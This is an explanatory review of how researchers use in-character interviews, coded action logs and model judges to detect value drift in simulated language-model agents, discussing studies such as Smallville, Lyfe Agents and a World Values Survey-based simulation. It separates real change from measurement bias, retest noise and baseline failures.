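# Interviews and coded action logs as evidence that simulated language-model agents' values drift

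## What does it mean for a simulated agent's values to drift?

Value drift is a lasting change in an agent's priorities, such as whether it puts fairness above profit or safety above novelty. Survey researchers have tracked such changes in human populations for decades. Researchers have recently begun to look for them in simulated characters that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They place a group of these characters in a simulated town, workplace or online community, run the simulation for days or weeks, and check whether the characters still hold their original values.

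Most conclusions about drift rest on in-character interviews and coded action logs. In an in-character interview, a researcher questions an agent, which answers as the character it plays. An action log is a time-stamped record of what the agent did, and a coder (a person or another language model) sorts its entries into categories such as "shares" or "deceives". Drift can make the answers or the categories differ between an early date and a late one, but so can a different question, a different set of memories in the prompt or a different coder.

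Drift matters more as simulations get longer. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) present a simulated world for observing agents over long periods and count behavioural drift among the dynamics that matter most over weeks and months.

### How an agent is built

In this literature, an agent is a language model run in a loop with a persona, a memory and a set of actions. Much of the later work follows the design that *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used for Smallville, a town of 25 characters modelled on the computer game The Sims.

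The persona is a written description of the character. A single paragraph describes John Lin, who runs the town pharmacy. He loves to help people, looks for ways to make getting medication easier, and has a wife, a son and certain neighbours. The software splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories. Everything the agent later perceives, does or plans is added to the same list, the memory stream, in ordinary English. The list soon grows too long for a model to use well all at once, so a scoring rule selects recent, important and relevant records for the prompt.

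The software also triggers a reflection two or three times per simulated day. It prompts the model to list high-level questions that the 100 latest records could answer, retrieves memories relevant to those questions, and prompts the model for general conclusions. These conclusions are stored in the memory stream with the observations. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks Klaus Mueller, a student character, to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. With only raw observations in the prompt, the agent names Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus passes often but barely knows. With the same model and question, but with reflections added to the prompt, including one about Klaus's passion for research, the agent names Maria, who also does research.

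The action loop connects these parts. At each time step, the agent receives observations of what is happening nearby, and the model decides whether to continue the current plan or react. The software turns the model's output into movement or conversation, which leads to new observations.

None of this alters the model's weights, the numbers that training left in the network. In symbols, the agent's output at time *t* is a draw from

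p<sub>θ</sub>(output | persona, memories retrieved at *t*, situation at *t*),

where θ stands for the weights. θ stays constant for the whole run, but the text to the right of the bar does not, and so the likely outputs change. In Smallville even the persona has no special protection, since it consists of the oldest entries in a growing list. Park and colleagues expect as much: they describe the starting memories as initial points from which the agent's "summary and behavior will evolve". Some change over a run is therefore part of the design, and a researcher who reports drift has to show something more specific, namely that the agent has come to weigh things differently. (Words like "decide" and "weigh" are a convenience. Park and colleagues caution that such language implies no human-like agency.)

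### Self-description, conduct and the underlying model

"The agent's values" can refer to how the agent describes itself, to what it does, or to what the underlying model tends to do under almost any persona. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) warns that these "need not coincide". In its simulation, twenty-five agents live in a desert and die if their water runs out. Each has a fixed initial profile of values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, plus a current copy that it may rewrite when it reflects. The software does not enforce the boundaries, so an agent can write one rule and act on another. In one run, an agent named Hale rewrote its profile five times without completing a trade. *MICROVERSE* defines identity drift narrowly, as a change in the written profile, and does not infer from such a change that the model has acquired a lasting value or that the agent's behavior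 has changed to match.

Directly manipulating a model can also change how it describes itself without changing how it behaves. In an experiment reported in *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers gave models personas with particular traits and then tried to detect the persona from the outputs. They could do this reliably from self-reported traits, but mostly not from sycophancy or risk-taking, the two behaviours measured.

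The underlying model's dispositions are the hardest to isolate, because they affect every answer and every action. One approach is to hold the persona constant and change the model. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) did this with six models in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. Ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona and a starting stance on subsidies for electric vehicles, discussed the issue for 20 rounds and filled in the same six-item questionnaire after each round. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions began at 0.47 and ended between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on the model.

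The same researchers ran a control in which agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly without any discussion. The spread still rose to 0.60 with gpt-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with claude-opus-5. A study that used only claude-opus-5 and had no such control could easily have attributed all of the convergence to peer influence. When the researchers instead assigned firmly committed personas, every agent in the five models tested kept its side if it heard no peers. With discussion, only 60% of the claude-opus-5 agents did. The experiment measured stances on an economic policy, which are narrower than values, and had three to five runs per condition. It still shows that persona and protocol alone do not determine how far an agent moves.

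In a less controlled example, the company behind Emergence World ran five simulated societies, each on a different model. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the agents in the Grok society committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. Each model ran only one society, so chance may explain part of the difference between models.

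Because the weights are constant, the model's dispositions cannot drift during a run unless the provider replaces the model behind the same name. How strongly the persona suppresses those dispositions can change, however. Ng and colleagues list several possible explanations for why a ruthless character might add a rule about protecting others: scarcity, a prompt that shows the old and new profiles side by side and so encourages the model to describe a change, or the training that makes models helpful and harmless. To choose between these explanations, they would need a matching condition without personas, which they have not yet run.

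An interview records how an agent describes itself, but only the part that the question and the retrieved memories bring out. A log records what the agent does, within the limits of what the simulation allows. MICROVERSE permits eight actions (move, wait, consume, scavenge, trade, talk, attack and signal), so a value that agents can express only by talking will leave little trace in their other actions. Neither method measures the model's dispositions directly. A researcher has to compare models, or compare runs with and without a persona, to study those.

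### What counts as a value

Most researchers take their definition of values from psychology. Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He distinguishes ten: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite, and summarises the circle with two axes: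 self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. The other common framework comes from the World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated across many countries since the early 1980s. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two dimensions: traditional to secular-rational values, which measures the role of religious doctrine, and survival to self-expression values, which measures how much autonomy individuals have in planning their lives. Researchers have used both frameworks in simulations. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, prompt models with short descriptions of Schwartz's values and test them with his 40-item questionnaire, while Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, assign personas positions on the two survey dimensions.

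Values matter relative to one another, so drift can be a change in how an agent ranks them. Schwartz (2022) stresses that almost any action bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among them guides behaviour. An agent that praises fairness on two dates may still have drifted if it now ranks security higher. An agent that shares less may have the same priorities but fewer goods. Values also influence behaviour without dictating it, as Yehudai and colleagues point out, so a single ungenerous act is weak evidence about an agent's values.

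### Observed change and real change

Ada is a hypothetical shopkeeper agent in a simulated town, and her persona includes the sentence "Ada believes that everyone in town deserves a fair deal." A researcher interviews her in character on day 1 and day 15, and each time asks her to rate from 1 to 10 how much fairness matters when she decides what to do with her stock. Meanwhile, the software logs each time a neighbour lacks something Ada can spare, and whether she shares it.

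Suppose the rating falls from 8 to 6. Each rating combines the real weight that fairness has for the agent, a systematic bias in the measurement, and random noise. If one rating is subtracted from the other, the result is

**observed change = real change + change in measurement bias + noise.**

The idea is familiar from medicine, where patients rate their own health before and after an illness. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) use the term "response shift" when observed change is "not fully explained by target change", where the target is what the questionnaire is meant to measure. In their example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The pain is as bad as before, but the patient's idea of the worst imaginable pain has changed. Response shift is narrower than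 the bias term in the identity, which also includes the effects of wording, question order and the wish to please.

With the noise set to zero, four versions of Ada's interviews show how the terms combine.

| | Real weight, day 1 → 15 | Bias, day 1 → 15 | Rating, day 1 → 15 | Observed change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, constant bias | 6 → 6 | +2 → +2 | 8 → 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift, constant bias | 6 → 4 | +2 → +2 | 8 → 6 | −2 | −2 |
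| No drift, changing bias | 6 → 6 | +2 → 0 | 8 → 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Drift, changing bias | 6 → 4 | 0 → +2 | 6 → 6 | 0 | −2 |

A constant bias shifts both ratings by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct. A researcher can therefore measure drift with a flawed question, provided the flaw stays the same. If the bias changes, it can make drift appear where there was none or hide drift that took place. The two cases with ratings of 8 and 6 look identical to anyone who has only the ratings. Even a constant bias can hide drift near the ends of the scale. If fairness fell from 9 to 8 and the bias were +2, both ratings would be 10, the top of the scale, and the drop would not show.

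Noise is easier to deal with. Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same prompt can yield different ratings. If each rating has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so a fall of 2 is weak evidence. If the researcher instead asks eight copies of Ada on each date and averages their answers, the standard deviation of the difference drops to √(2/8), or 0.5. Yehudai and colleagues repeated each of their prompts 100 times. Repetition does not remove bias, because the average of many answers to a slanted question is still slanted.

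In *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, Smith (2005) gives survey researchers this law: "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." He adds that the same wording can still come to measure something different. A pension of $200 a month was a lavish proposal in the 1930s and would sound miserly today. Likewise, if flour has become scarce by day 15, a question about giving away a sack of it describes a larger sacrifice for Ada than it did before.

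To use the identity, a researcher must also decide what the target is. Vanier and colleagues list reprioritization as one cause of response shift. It is a change in how much importance a patient attaches to different parts of life. This complicates a doctor's attempt to tell whether a treatment worked, but it is what a researcher studying value drift hopes to find. The researcher also has to choose between self-description and conduct as the target, since Ada's account of herself may really have changed while her treatment of customers has not.

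Interpreting the log takes as much care as interpreting the interview. Suppose Ada shared on 8 of 10 occasions on day 1 and on 3 of 4 on day 15. The number of generous acts fell by more than half, but the rate fell only from 80% to 75%, which with four occasions is no evidence of change. The coding can also shift, for instance if a coder files a steep discount under "shares" in the early entries and under "sells" in the later ones. Smith describes a human case from Detroit, where answers to an open-ended question seemed to have changed considerably between 1955 and 1971. The differences disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 answers.

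## How are agents interviewed in character, and what do believability ratings show?

Researchers who interview agents in character mostly follow a method from Smallville, a simulated town. Park and colleagues ran the town for two simulated days, interviewed the agents, and asked people to rank the answers by believability. They wanted to test whether each part of their memory system made the agents more convincing. Other researchers have since used similar interviews to look for changes in what agents believe or prefer, which the original ranking was not designed to detect.

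### The Smallville interviews

The interview had 25 questions, five for each of five abilities. Self-knowledge questions included "Give an introduction of yourself", and memory questions included "Who is running for mayor?" Planning questions were about what the agent would be doing at a certain hour. Reaction questions described small emergencies, such as a burning breakfast, and reflection questions required a judgement about someone, such as what to give an acquaintance for a birthday. None required the agent to weigh one value against another, though "What inspires you in life the most right now, and why?" came closest.

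Park and colleagues recruited 100 raters online. Each rater watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent's life and could read everything in its memory stream. The rater then read one question per ability, with answers from five sources, and ranked the sources from most to least believable. One source was the full system. Three were reduced versions of it: one had no access to reflections, one had no access to reflections or plans, and one had no access to the memory stream at all. The last was a human crowdworker who had watched the same replay, read the same memories and written answers in the agent's voice.

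The software withheld memories only during the interview, so every version answered as the same agent after the same two days, but their answers differed. Abigail Chen, an animator, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she answered without her memories, but called him "an incredible person" when she had them.

To turn the rankings into scores, the researchers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Xbox Live uses for online games. TrueSkill treats each ranking as a match between five players. It assumes that a player's performance varies from match to match around an underlying skill, and it estimates that skill (μ) and the uncertainty of the estimate (σ) from the order in which the players finish. The chance that source A outranks source B is

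P(A outranks B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(2β² + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is the variation in performance between matches. The last column below applies this formula with TrueSkill's usual β of about 4.17.

| Source of the answers | Rating (μ) | σ | Chance that the full system outranks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
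| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

Each rating shows only how believable a source was relative to the others. TrueSkill normally starts every player at 25, and these five ratings average 25.3. If all five sources had been much more or much less convincing, the ratings would have been about the same. If a researcher repeated the exercise on day 15 and the full system scored 29.89 again, it would still be ahead of the other sources by a similar margin, but its agents could have become less believable or changed their values entirely.

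Park and colleagues also report that the full system and the version without memory differ by eight standard deviations (d = 8.16). The standard deviation here is the uncertainty of the rating, which shrinks as more raters take part, so a larger panel with the same preferences would have produced a larger d. The 93% in the table gives a better idea of how often people preferred one version to the other.

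### Checking answers against memory

The same study included interviews whose answers could be checked. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez knew about the Valentine's Day party she was planning, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. After two days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Thirteen knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. For each yes, the researchers searched the agent's memory stream and found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

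They also asked every agent, before and after the simulation, whether it knew each of the others. Mutual acquaintances rose from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. The agents made up six of their 453 answers about knowing other agents, or 1.3%. This is good evidence of a real change, because each claim of acquaintance can be checked against a record.

However, the check covered only agents who claimed to know something, so it would have missed an agent who wrongly denied it. In the believability interviews, Rajiv replied "I haven't been following the election too closely", although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Someone studying civic engagement could easily have mistaken this failed memory search for apathy. Other answers were broadly right but included false details. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next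 day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*.

Memory records can't verify an agent's answers about its values. Ada's memory stream can show whether she has heard about a party, but not how much fairness matters to her. It may contain a reflection such as "Ada cares about treating people fairly", but the model wrote that too, so it is another self-description that needs explaining. Even a true statement doesn't guarantee that an agent will act accordingly. Four of the agents invited to the party expressed interest in it but made no plan to go.

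### Why a believable answer may be wrong about values

Believability suited the original study. Park and colleagues took the idea from research on animation and game characters, in which a believable agent provides an "illusion of life". A player wants a shopkeeper who seems to have concerns of her own, but a researcher studying drift needs to know whether she describes those concerns accurately and whether her account has changed since two weeks ago.

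Suppose that by day 15 Ada has started withholding flour from neighbours who need it. If an interviewer asks about her stock, she might say, "Everyone here deserves a fair deal, and I try to give them one." Or she might say, "I keep more for myself than I used to." A rater who has read her persona will probably find the first answer more in character, and may take the second, accurate answer for a slip by the model. The answer that hides the drift would then rank higher. A careful rater who remembered the flour might reverse the order, but the Smallville raters had only about half an hour for the replay, the memories and 25 answers.

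Even a perfectly attentive rater could miss a change in values, because the rater is judging plausibility. If thieves emptied Ada's shop on day 10, she could believably put fairness first before the robbery and security first after it, so her believability rating would stay the same even though her values had changed. If she made the same switch without a robbery, a rater might mark her down for being out of character and so record a real change as poor role-play. Raters could also make the opposite mistake, because an agent can take up a new interest just to be agreeable, as Isabella may have done with literature, and still sound natural.

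The crowdworkers' result gives some reason to think that raters respond to more than accuracy. The crowdworkers had read the agents' memories, but their answers were not rated significantly differently from those of the version with no memory, so knowing the facts was not enough to earn a high rating. They may have put in little effort; Park and colleagues meant them as a basic standard of competence, not as the best that people can do. Or the model may have written more fluently. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that fluent, assertive or authoritative language leads human evaluators to overestimate quality. The Smallville data are not enough to separate these explanations.

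Many other studies have this problem too, because a simulation can pass their tests by looking right to a reader. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of human social behaviour with language-model agents. Twelve of them used the judgement of researchers, crowdworkers or language models as a main method of validation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses the Smallville rankings alongside experiments in which people try to tell human from machine text.

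In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg set a stricter standard for simulations. They require validation to concern the outcome the model is meant to inform, draw on human data or pre-registered experimental benchmarks, and hold up across several runs. A believability rating does not meet the first requirement for a claim of value drift, because it measures plausibility rather than change.

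### Interviews before and after

Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023), in *Lyfe Agents*, came closer to measuring change by interviewing agents before and after a simulation and comparing the answers. The software first retrieved the 15 memories most relevant to the opening question and had the model summarise them. The agent then chatted with a character called "the interviewer". The researchers asked each question three times to allow for random variation, and treated a consistent answer as a sign of a more resilient belief or preference.

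In one scenario, eight school students had to choose a club. Lorenzo wanted to start an anime club and Julian a soccer club. The interviewer asked, "If you had to choose, which club do you want to join?", and the researchers sorted the answers into "anime club", "soccer club" and "indecisive". They interviewed each agent three times at the start and 18 times at the end, three after each of six simulations, and restored the agent to the same state before each repetition. Fatima, who had no memories about either club, was indecisive all three times at the start and chose anime in 56% of the later interviews. Her best friend Yi chose it about as often. Aaliyah was also indecisive at the start but later chose anime in only 22% of interviews.

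Fatima's change is believable in the ordinary sense, and the repetition makes it more than an anecdote. But three interviews are a weak baseline, because an agent that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it three times in a row in about a third of trials. Three interviews therefore don't justify Kaiya and colleagues' description of Fatima and Aaliyah's initial indecision as "impenetrably robust".

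Lorenzo's answers show how much this can matter. He chose the anime club, which he was trying to found, in one of the three early interviews and 14 of the 18 later ones. That rate more than doubled, which could be read as drift, but one answer in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Many of his other answers named a "Sakuramachi club", apparently inspired by the cultural interests in his backstory, and the coding rules counted any club other than anime or soccer as "indecisive". The researchers interpret the later interviews as Lorenzo staying loyal to his club, which is probably right, and consider his baseline unusual.

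A murder mystery in the same study shows another kind of noise. An agent named Marta never identified the culprit before the simulations, but did so in 33.3% of interviews afterwards, with a standard deviation across runs of 47.1 percentage points. That spread is possible only if she named him in all three interviews after a third of the runs and in none after the rest. Because her answers never varied within a run, a researcher who ran the simulation once and asked three times would have seen a firm conviction, but its content would have depended on how the conversations in that run happened to go.

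These interviews were about clubs and suspects, which are narrower topics than values. But they allow a comparison over time that the Smallville ranking does not, and the repetitions give at least a rough idea of how much an answer varies by chance.

### What people's own inconsistency shows

A good estimate of how much people's answers move when nothing has changed comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In that study, an AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each transcript, on average 6,491 words, into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person. The model's answers can be checked against the real person's, which isn't possible with an invented character like Ada.

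The people and their agents answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Random guessing would match a person's answer about 27% of the time. The agents matched it 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, however, they matched their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time. The researchers divided one figure by the other:

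**normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85.**

The agents matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is not a raw agreement rate, and that it describes answers to questionnaires and tasks, not fidelity over time. A November 2026 revision of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. In the revision, the interview-based agents matched 69.4% of answers, and people matched themselves about 80% of the time. People also played economic games for real money, and none of the prompted simulations predicted an individual's choices in those games more closely than the sample average did. Park, Zou and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour.

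The denominator, 81.25% consistency, means that the average participant gave a different answer to about 33 of the 177 questions after two weeks. The researchers argue that two weeks is too short for many of these attitudes to change, so most of the 33 must be noise. Anyone studying drift who compared the two sets of answers without knowing this could mistake the noise for a large shift in American opinion.

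The same reasoning applies to agents, and the test is easier to run on them. A person who takes the same survey twice in an afternoon will remember the first round, but a researcher can copy Ada's complete state on day 1 and question both copies before any time passes for either. Suppose the copies agree on 16 of 20 multiple-choice questions about values. If Ada's answers on day 1 and day 15 agree on 15, there is no sign of drift. If they agree on only 7, noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though a change in measurement bias still could.

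Ada needs her own retest figure, because a model may vary more or less than a person does. Ideally, each question would have one too. General Social Survey questions that were less reliable when the same people were surveyed every two years also tended to get less consistent answers over two weeks (r = 0.68 across 131 questions). A single allowance for noise would therefore be too large for the more reliable questions, hiding real drift, and too small for the less reliable ones, where noise would be mistaken for drift.

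### Evaluation since 2025

Evaluation methods have multiplied, with little agreement on which to use. In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched 1,676 papers on role-playing agents, analysed the 122 that met their criteria, and described the choice of metrics as inconsistent and often arbitrary. They distinguish internal consistency (coherence between an agent's assigned traits and its behaviour) from external alignment (agreement with real human behaviour or some other outside truth). A falling internal consistency score could be a sign of drift, but it could equally mean that the model is getting worse at playing the part.

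Language models now do much of the rating, which makes it affordable to score long interactions. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-play in extended conversations, compared its model judge with a human annotator on a five-point scale. On measures of dialogue quality, the two gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time. That agreement is respectable for comparing whole systems, because many scores are averaged. But a drop from 4 to 3 on a single answer between two dates is well within the range of ordinary disagreement between raters.

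*From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 between its judge and two human annotators, who correlated at 0.88 with each other. The judge is evidently almost as good as another person at telling better answers from worse. But a correlation over a mixed pool of answers doesn't show whether the judge is equally strict with early and late ones, as it must be for a comparison over time.

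The most relevant development is that some benchmarks no longer count all change as failure. *ArcANE* (2026) scores an agent on each phase of a character's story and on the whole trajectory, so an agent can lose marks for failing to change on time. This improves on asking whether an answer sounds like the character, but it requires a story to score against. An open-ended simulation has no such story, so there is no record of what Ada should value on day 15.

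The human checks on these judges are still fairly weak. Three annotators reviewed 70 of the ArcANE judge's verdicts, and a majority found 61 of them plausible. But when the annotators rescored answers, they could see the judge's score first. *ArcANE* acknowledges that the rescoring measures how far people adjust the judge's scores, not how they compare with scores from people who score blind.

*EvolvingWorld* (2026), which follows characters through several scenes of a story, used pairwise comparisons instead, and annotators spent about an hour on each. In one match-up, people preferred the characters played by Claude-4.6-Opus to those played by GPT-5-Chat 95% of the time. The model judge preferred Claude's characters every time, so it agreed with people in 95% of cases, but a judge that picked Claude without reading anything would have scored the same. Comparisons this one-sided cannot show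 whether the judge would notice a modest change in one character between an early scene and a late one.

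## Did the agent hold its assigned values at the start?

Showing that an agent's values drifted requires an early measurement to compare with the later one. The persona can't replace that measurement, because it only records what the researcher assigned. For example, Ada's persona commits her to a fair deal for everyone in town. If she is hoarding flour on day 15, her sense of fairness may have worn away, but the model may also have ignored that line of the persona from the first morning. In that case, Ada has been hoarding all along and her values haven't drifted.

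### Expressing a value and keeping it

Atif and colleagues use the word "instantiation" for whether an agent expresses its assigned values when it is first deployed, and "retention" for whether it goes on expressing them through repeated conversations. If A is the assigned position on some scale, B the position the agent expresses at the start and E the position it expresses at the end, then

**E − A = (B − A) + (E − B).**

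Drift is only E − B, the change in an agent's behavior from the start of the simulation to the end. Suppose Ada's persona implies a weight of 8 for fairness, but she behaves as if it were 5 on both day 1 and day 15. She hasn't drifted, because the three-point gap from her persona was already there on day 1.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar separation when they score dialogue. A judge model returns J = 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a persona P and an agent's lines r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>T</sub>,

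prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> J(P, r<sub>t</sub>),

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ<sub>t≥2</sub> min<sub>i<t</sub> J(r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>).

Because the score is a minimum, a line scores 0 if it contradicts even one earlier line. If Ada tells every customer from the first day that she charges whatever people will pay, her line-to-line consistency is 1 because she never contradicts herself, but her prompt-to-line consistency is 0 because what she says contradicts her persona.

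### A simulation with values taken from a survey

Atif and colleagues measured both properties in the same agents. They sampled 1,238 World Values Survey respondents from eight cultural regions and wrote a persona for each, with details such as age, country, religion and job. They used each person's answers to ten questions to place the agent at either end or in the middle of each of the survey's two value dimensions. They also randomly assigned each agent a communication style, which affected how persuasive and how receptive it was.

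The software then paired agents from different cultural backgrounds to privately discuss a claim relevant to their occupation, for example that farmers need limits on irrigation or that the retirement age should rise. Across 15 topics, the agents held 3,895 conversations, about six per agent, with an average of ten turns each. The simulation ran on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B.

A judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, rated each agent's values from its conversations on two five-point scales, one from strongly traditional to strongly secular-rational and the other from strongly survival-focused to strongly self-expressive. It rated them once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history. Under the strict rule, an agent assigned traditional values counted as faithful only if the judge rated it as strongly or leaning traditional. The lenient rule also accepted "balanced".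 An agent counted as having drifted if its position over the whole history differed from its position in the first two conversations, again under a strict or a lenient rule. The last column of the table covers the agents placed at the traditional end of one scale and the survival end of the other.

| Model | Faithful at the start: strict (lenient) | Drifted: strict (lenient) | Traditional/survival group: assigned → final |
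|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% (52.5%) | 1.9% (0.8%) | 10.3% → 18.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% (47.5%) | 3.9% (1.0%) | 10.3% → 37.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% (37.1%) | 6.4% (2.4%) | 10.3% → 39.2% |

Under the strict rule, most agents on every model failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, and very few changed afterwards.

### Two starting points, two stories

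A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the agents' arguments had moved their society towards tradition and security. With Gemma-4-E4B, the traditional/survival group nearly quadrupled. The share of agents in the middle of both dimensions fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%, depending on the model. The largest shift between groups, from traditional/balanced to traditional/survival, involved 12.8% to 21.2% of all agents.

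But the 10.3% is the share that the researchers assigned before any agent had spoken. If the strict rule counts every move between the middle and the ends, later change can explain at most 6.4 of the 28.9 percentage points by which the group grew with Gemma-4-E4B. The other 22.5 points or more were already there in the first two conversations. By the same calculation, at least three-quarters of the growth with the other two models was also there at the start. Most of the moderate agents that Atif and colleagues describe as "moving toward Traditional/Survival" were never moderate in conversation, although the description sounds like drift.

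Even two conversations are rather late for a baseline. An agent that gives way to its first partner has changed before the baseline is complete, and Atif and colleagues would count it as having failed to express its values. They chose the first two conversations because the agents had accumulated little memory by then. *Persistent Personas?* instead gave each model test questions before any dialogue and again after progressively longer stretches of it, and did the same with a model that had no persona. Over more than 100 rounds, the personality scores of the role-playing models moved away from their characters and towards those of the model without a persona.

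An agent in the survey-based simulation wrote only about 30 messages in total, each meant to be 30 words or fewer. The low drift rate found there may not hold over runs as long as those in *Persistent Personas?*.

### How much drift could the measure miss?

The final rating covers the agent's whole history, including the two conversations that serve as the baseline. With an average of 6.16 conversations per agent, those two make up about 32% of the material. If the judge weighs all conversations equally, and an agent's average position is b in the first two and l in the later ones, the measured change is

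(0.32b + 0.68l) − b = 0.68(l − b),

or about two-thirds of the real one. Changes that come late shrink further. Put the traditional to secular-rational scale at −2 to +2, and take an agent that leans traditional (−1) for four conversations and secular (+1) for the last two. Its average over all six is −0.33, which is closest to "balanced". The strict rule would record drift and the lenient rule would not, although the agent has crossed to the other side. The judge may have given the last conversations more weight than this, since its prompt asked for the overall orientation at the end of the history. A separate rating of the last two conversations would have avoided the problem.

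The judge also gave both ratings in a single response, with the overall rating first. A language model that has just labelled an agent as leaning traditional overall is fairly likely to give the same label to its values at the start.

The lenient rule treats both "strongly traditional" and "balanced" as compatible with a traditional persona, so it doesn't count a move from one to the other as drift, even though that move covers half the scale. The strict rule counts even a move from "leaning traditional" to "balanced", although these labels are neighbours and a second reading of the same text might swap them. On each model, more than half of the drift found under the strict rule disappears under the lenient one, so much of it probably consists of moves into or out of "balanced".

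The percentages are also shares of all agents, including those that never expressed their assigned values and so had nothing to retain. With Gemma-4-E4B, 32.1% of agents were faithful at the start and 6.4% of all agents drifted. If every agent that drifted had been faithful at first, a fifth of the faithful agents lost their values. The same calculation gives upper limits of 9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 4% for GPT-4o. The true rates could be anywhere between zero and these limits.

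The prompts discouraged change. Each turn began by restating the agent's assigned values, and the instructions described values in general as "deeply ingrained". After each conversation, the software also added to the agent's memory an estimate of how the conversation had affected the agent's values, which could encourage or discourage change in later conversations.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues avoided the overlap by using only final-round answers as the endpoint. In their groups of firmly committed personas, the claude-opus-5 agents finished on average 0.51 from their assigned stances, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without discussion, they finished 0.26 away. These distances are measured from the assigned stance, so some of the 0.26 may have been present in the agents' first answers. But any such gap should be about the same in both conditions, so the difference of 0.25 is a reasonable estimate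 of what discussion added. Atif and colleagues studied values and used other models, so they did not necessarily miss drift of that size.

### Why did so many agents fail at the start?

Some of these agents may have held their assigned values after all. *Inglehart's values* lists the ten survey questions behind the two dimensions. They ask, for example, how important God is in a person's life, whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified, whether most people can be trusted, and whether the person would sign a petition. The simulated agents instead discussed crop prices, shop automation and unemployment benefits. In two conversations an agent wrote about ten short messages, and a devout agent could easily discuss irrigation without mentioning God. Topics about jobs and income also invite talk of economic security, which the judge's instructions list under survival values, and this could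 account for some of the apparent rapid shift towards those values.

Atif and colleagues call the attribution of values from dialogue inherently subjective and treat their percentages as approximate. They base their conclusion on the contrast between frequent failure at the start and rare change later. Agreement between their judge and two human annotators on 40 conversations was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Another candidate judge, GPT-5.2, reached only 0.10.

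The contrast also depends on two different comparisons. The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing a person's survey answers with a judge's reading of a conversation, and drift by comparing two readings by the same judge. A judge that found survival values in every conversation would therefore produce a large early gap and little drift, even if the agents had expressed their assigned values well.

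It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the failure rate varied among agents that faced the same judge and topics. Gemma-4-E4B did clearly worse than the other two models. A persuasive communication style multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by about five on GPT-4o and by more than three on the other models. Atif and colleagues suspect that a model told to persuade will argue in whatever way is most effective and acceptable, at the expense of its assigned profile.

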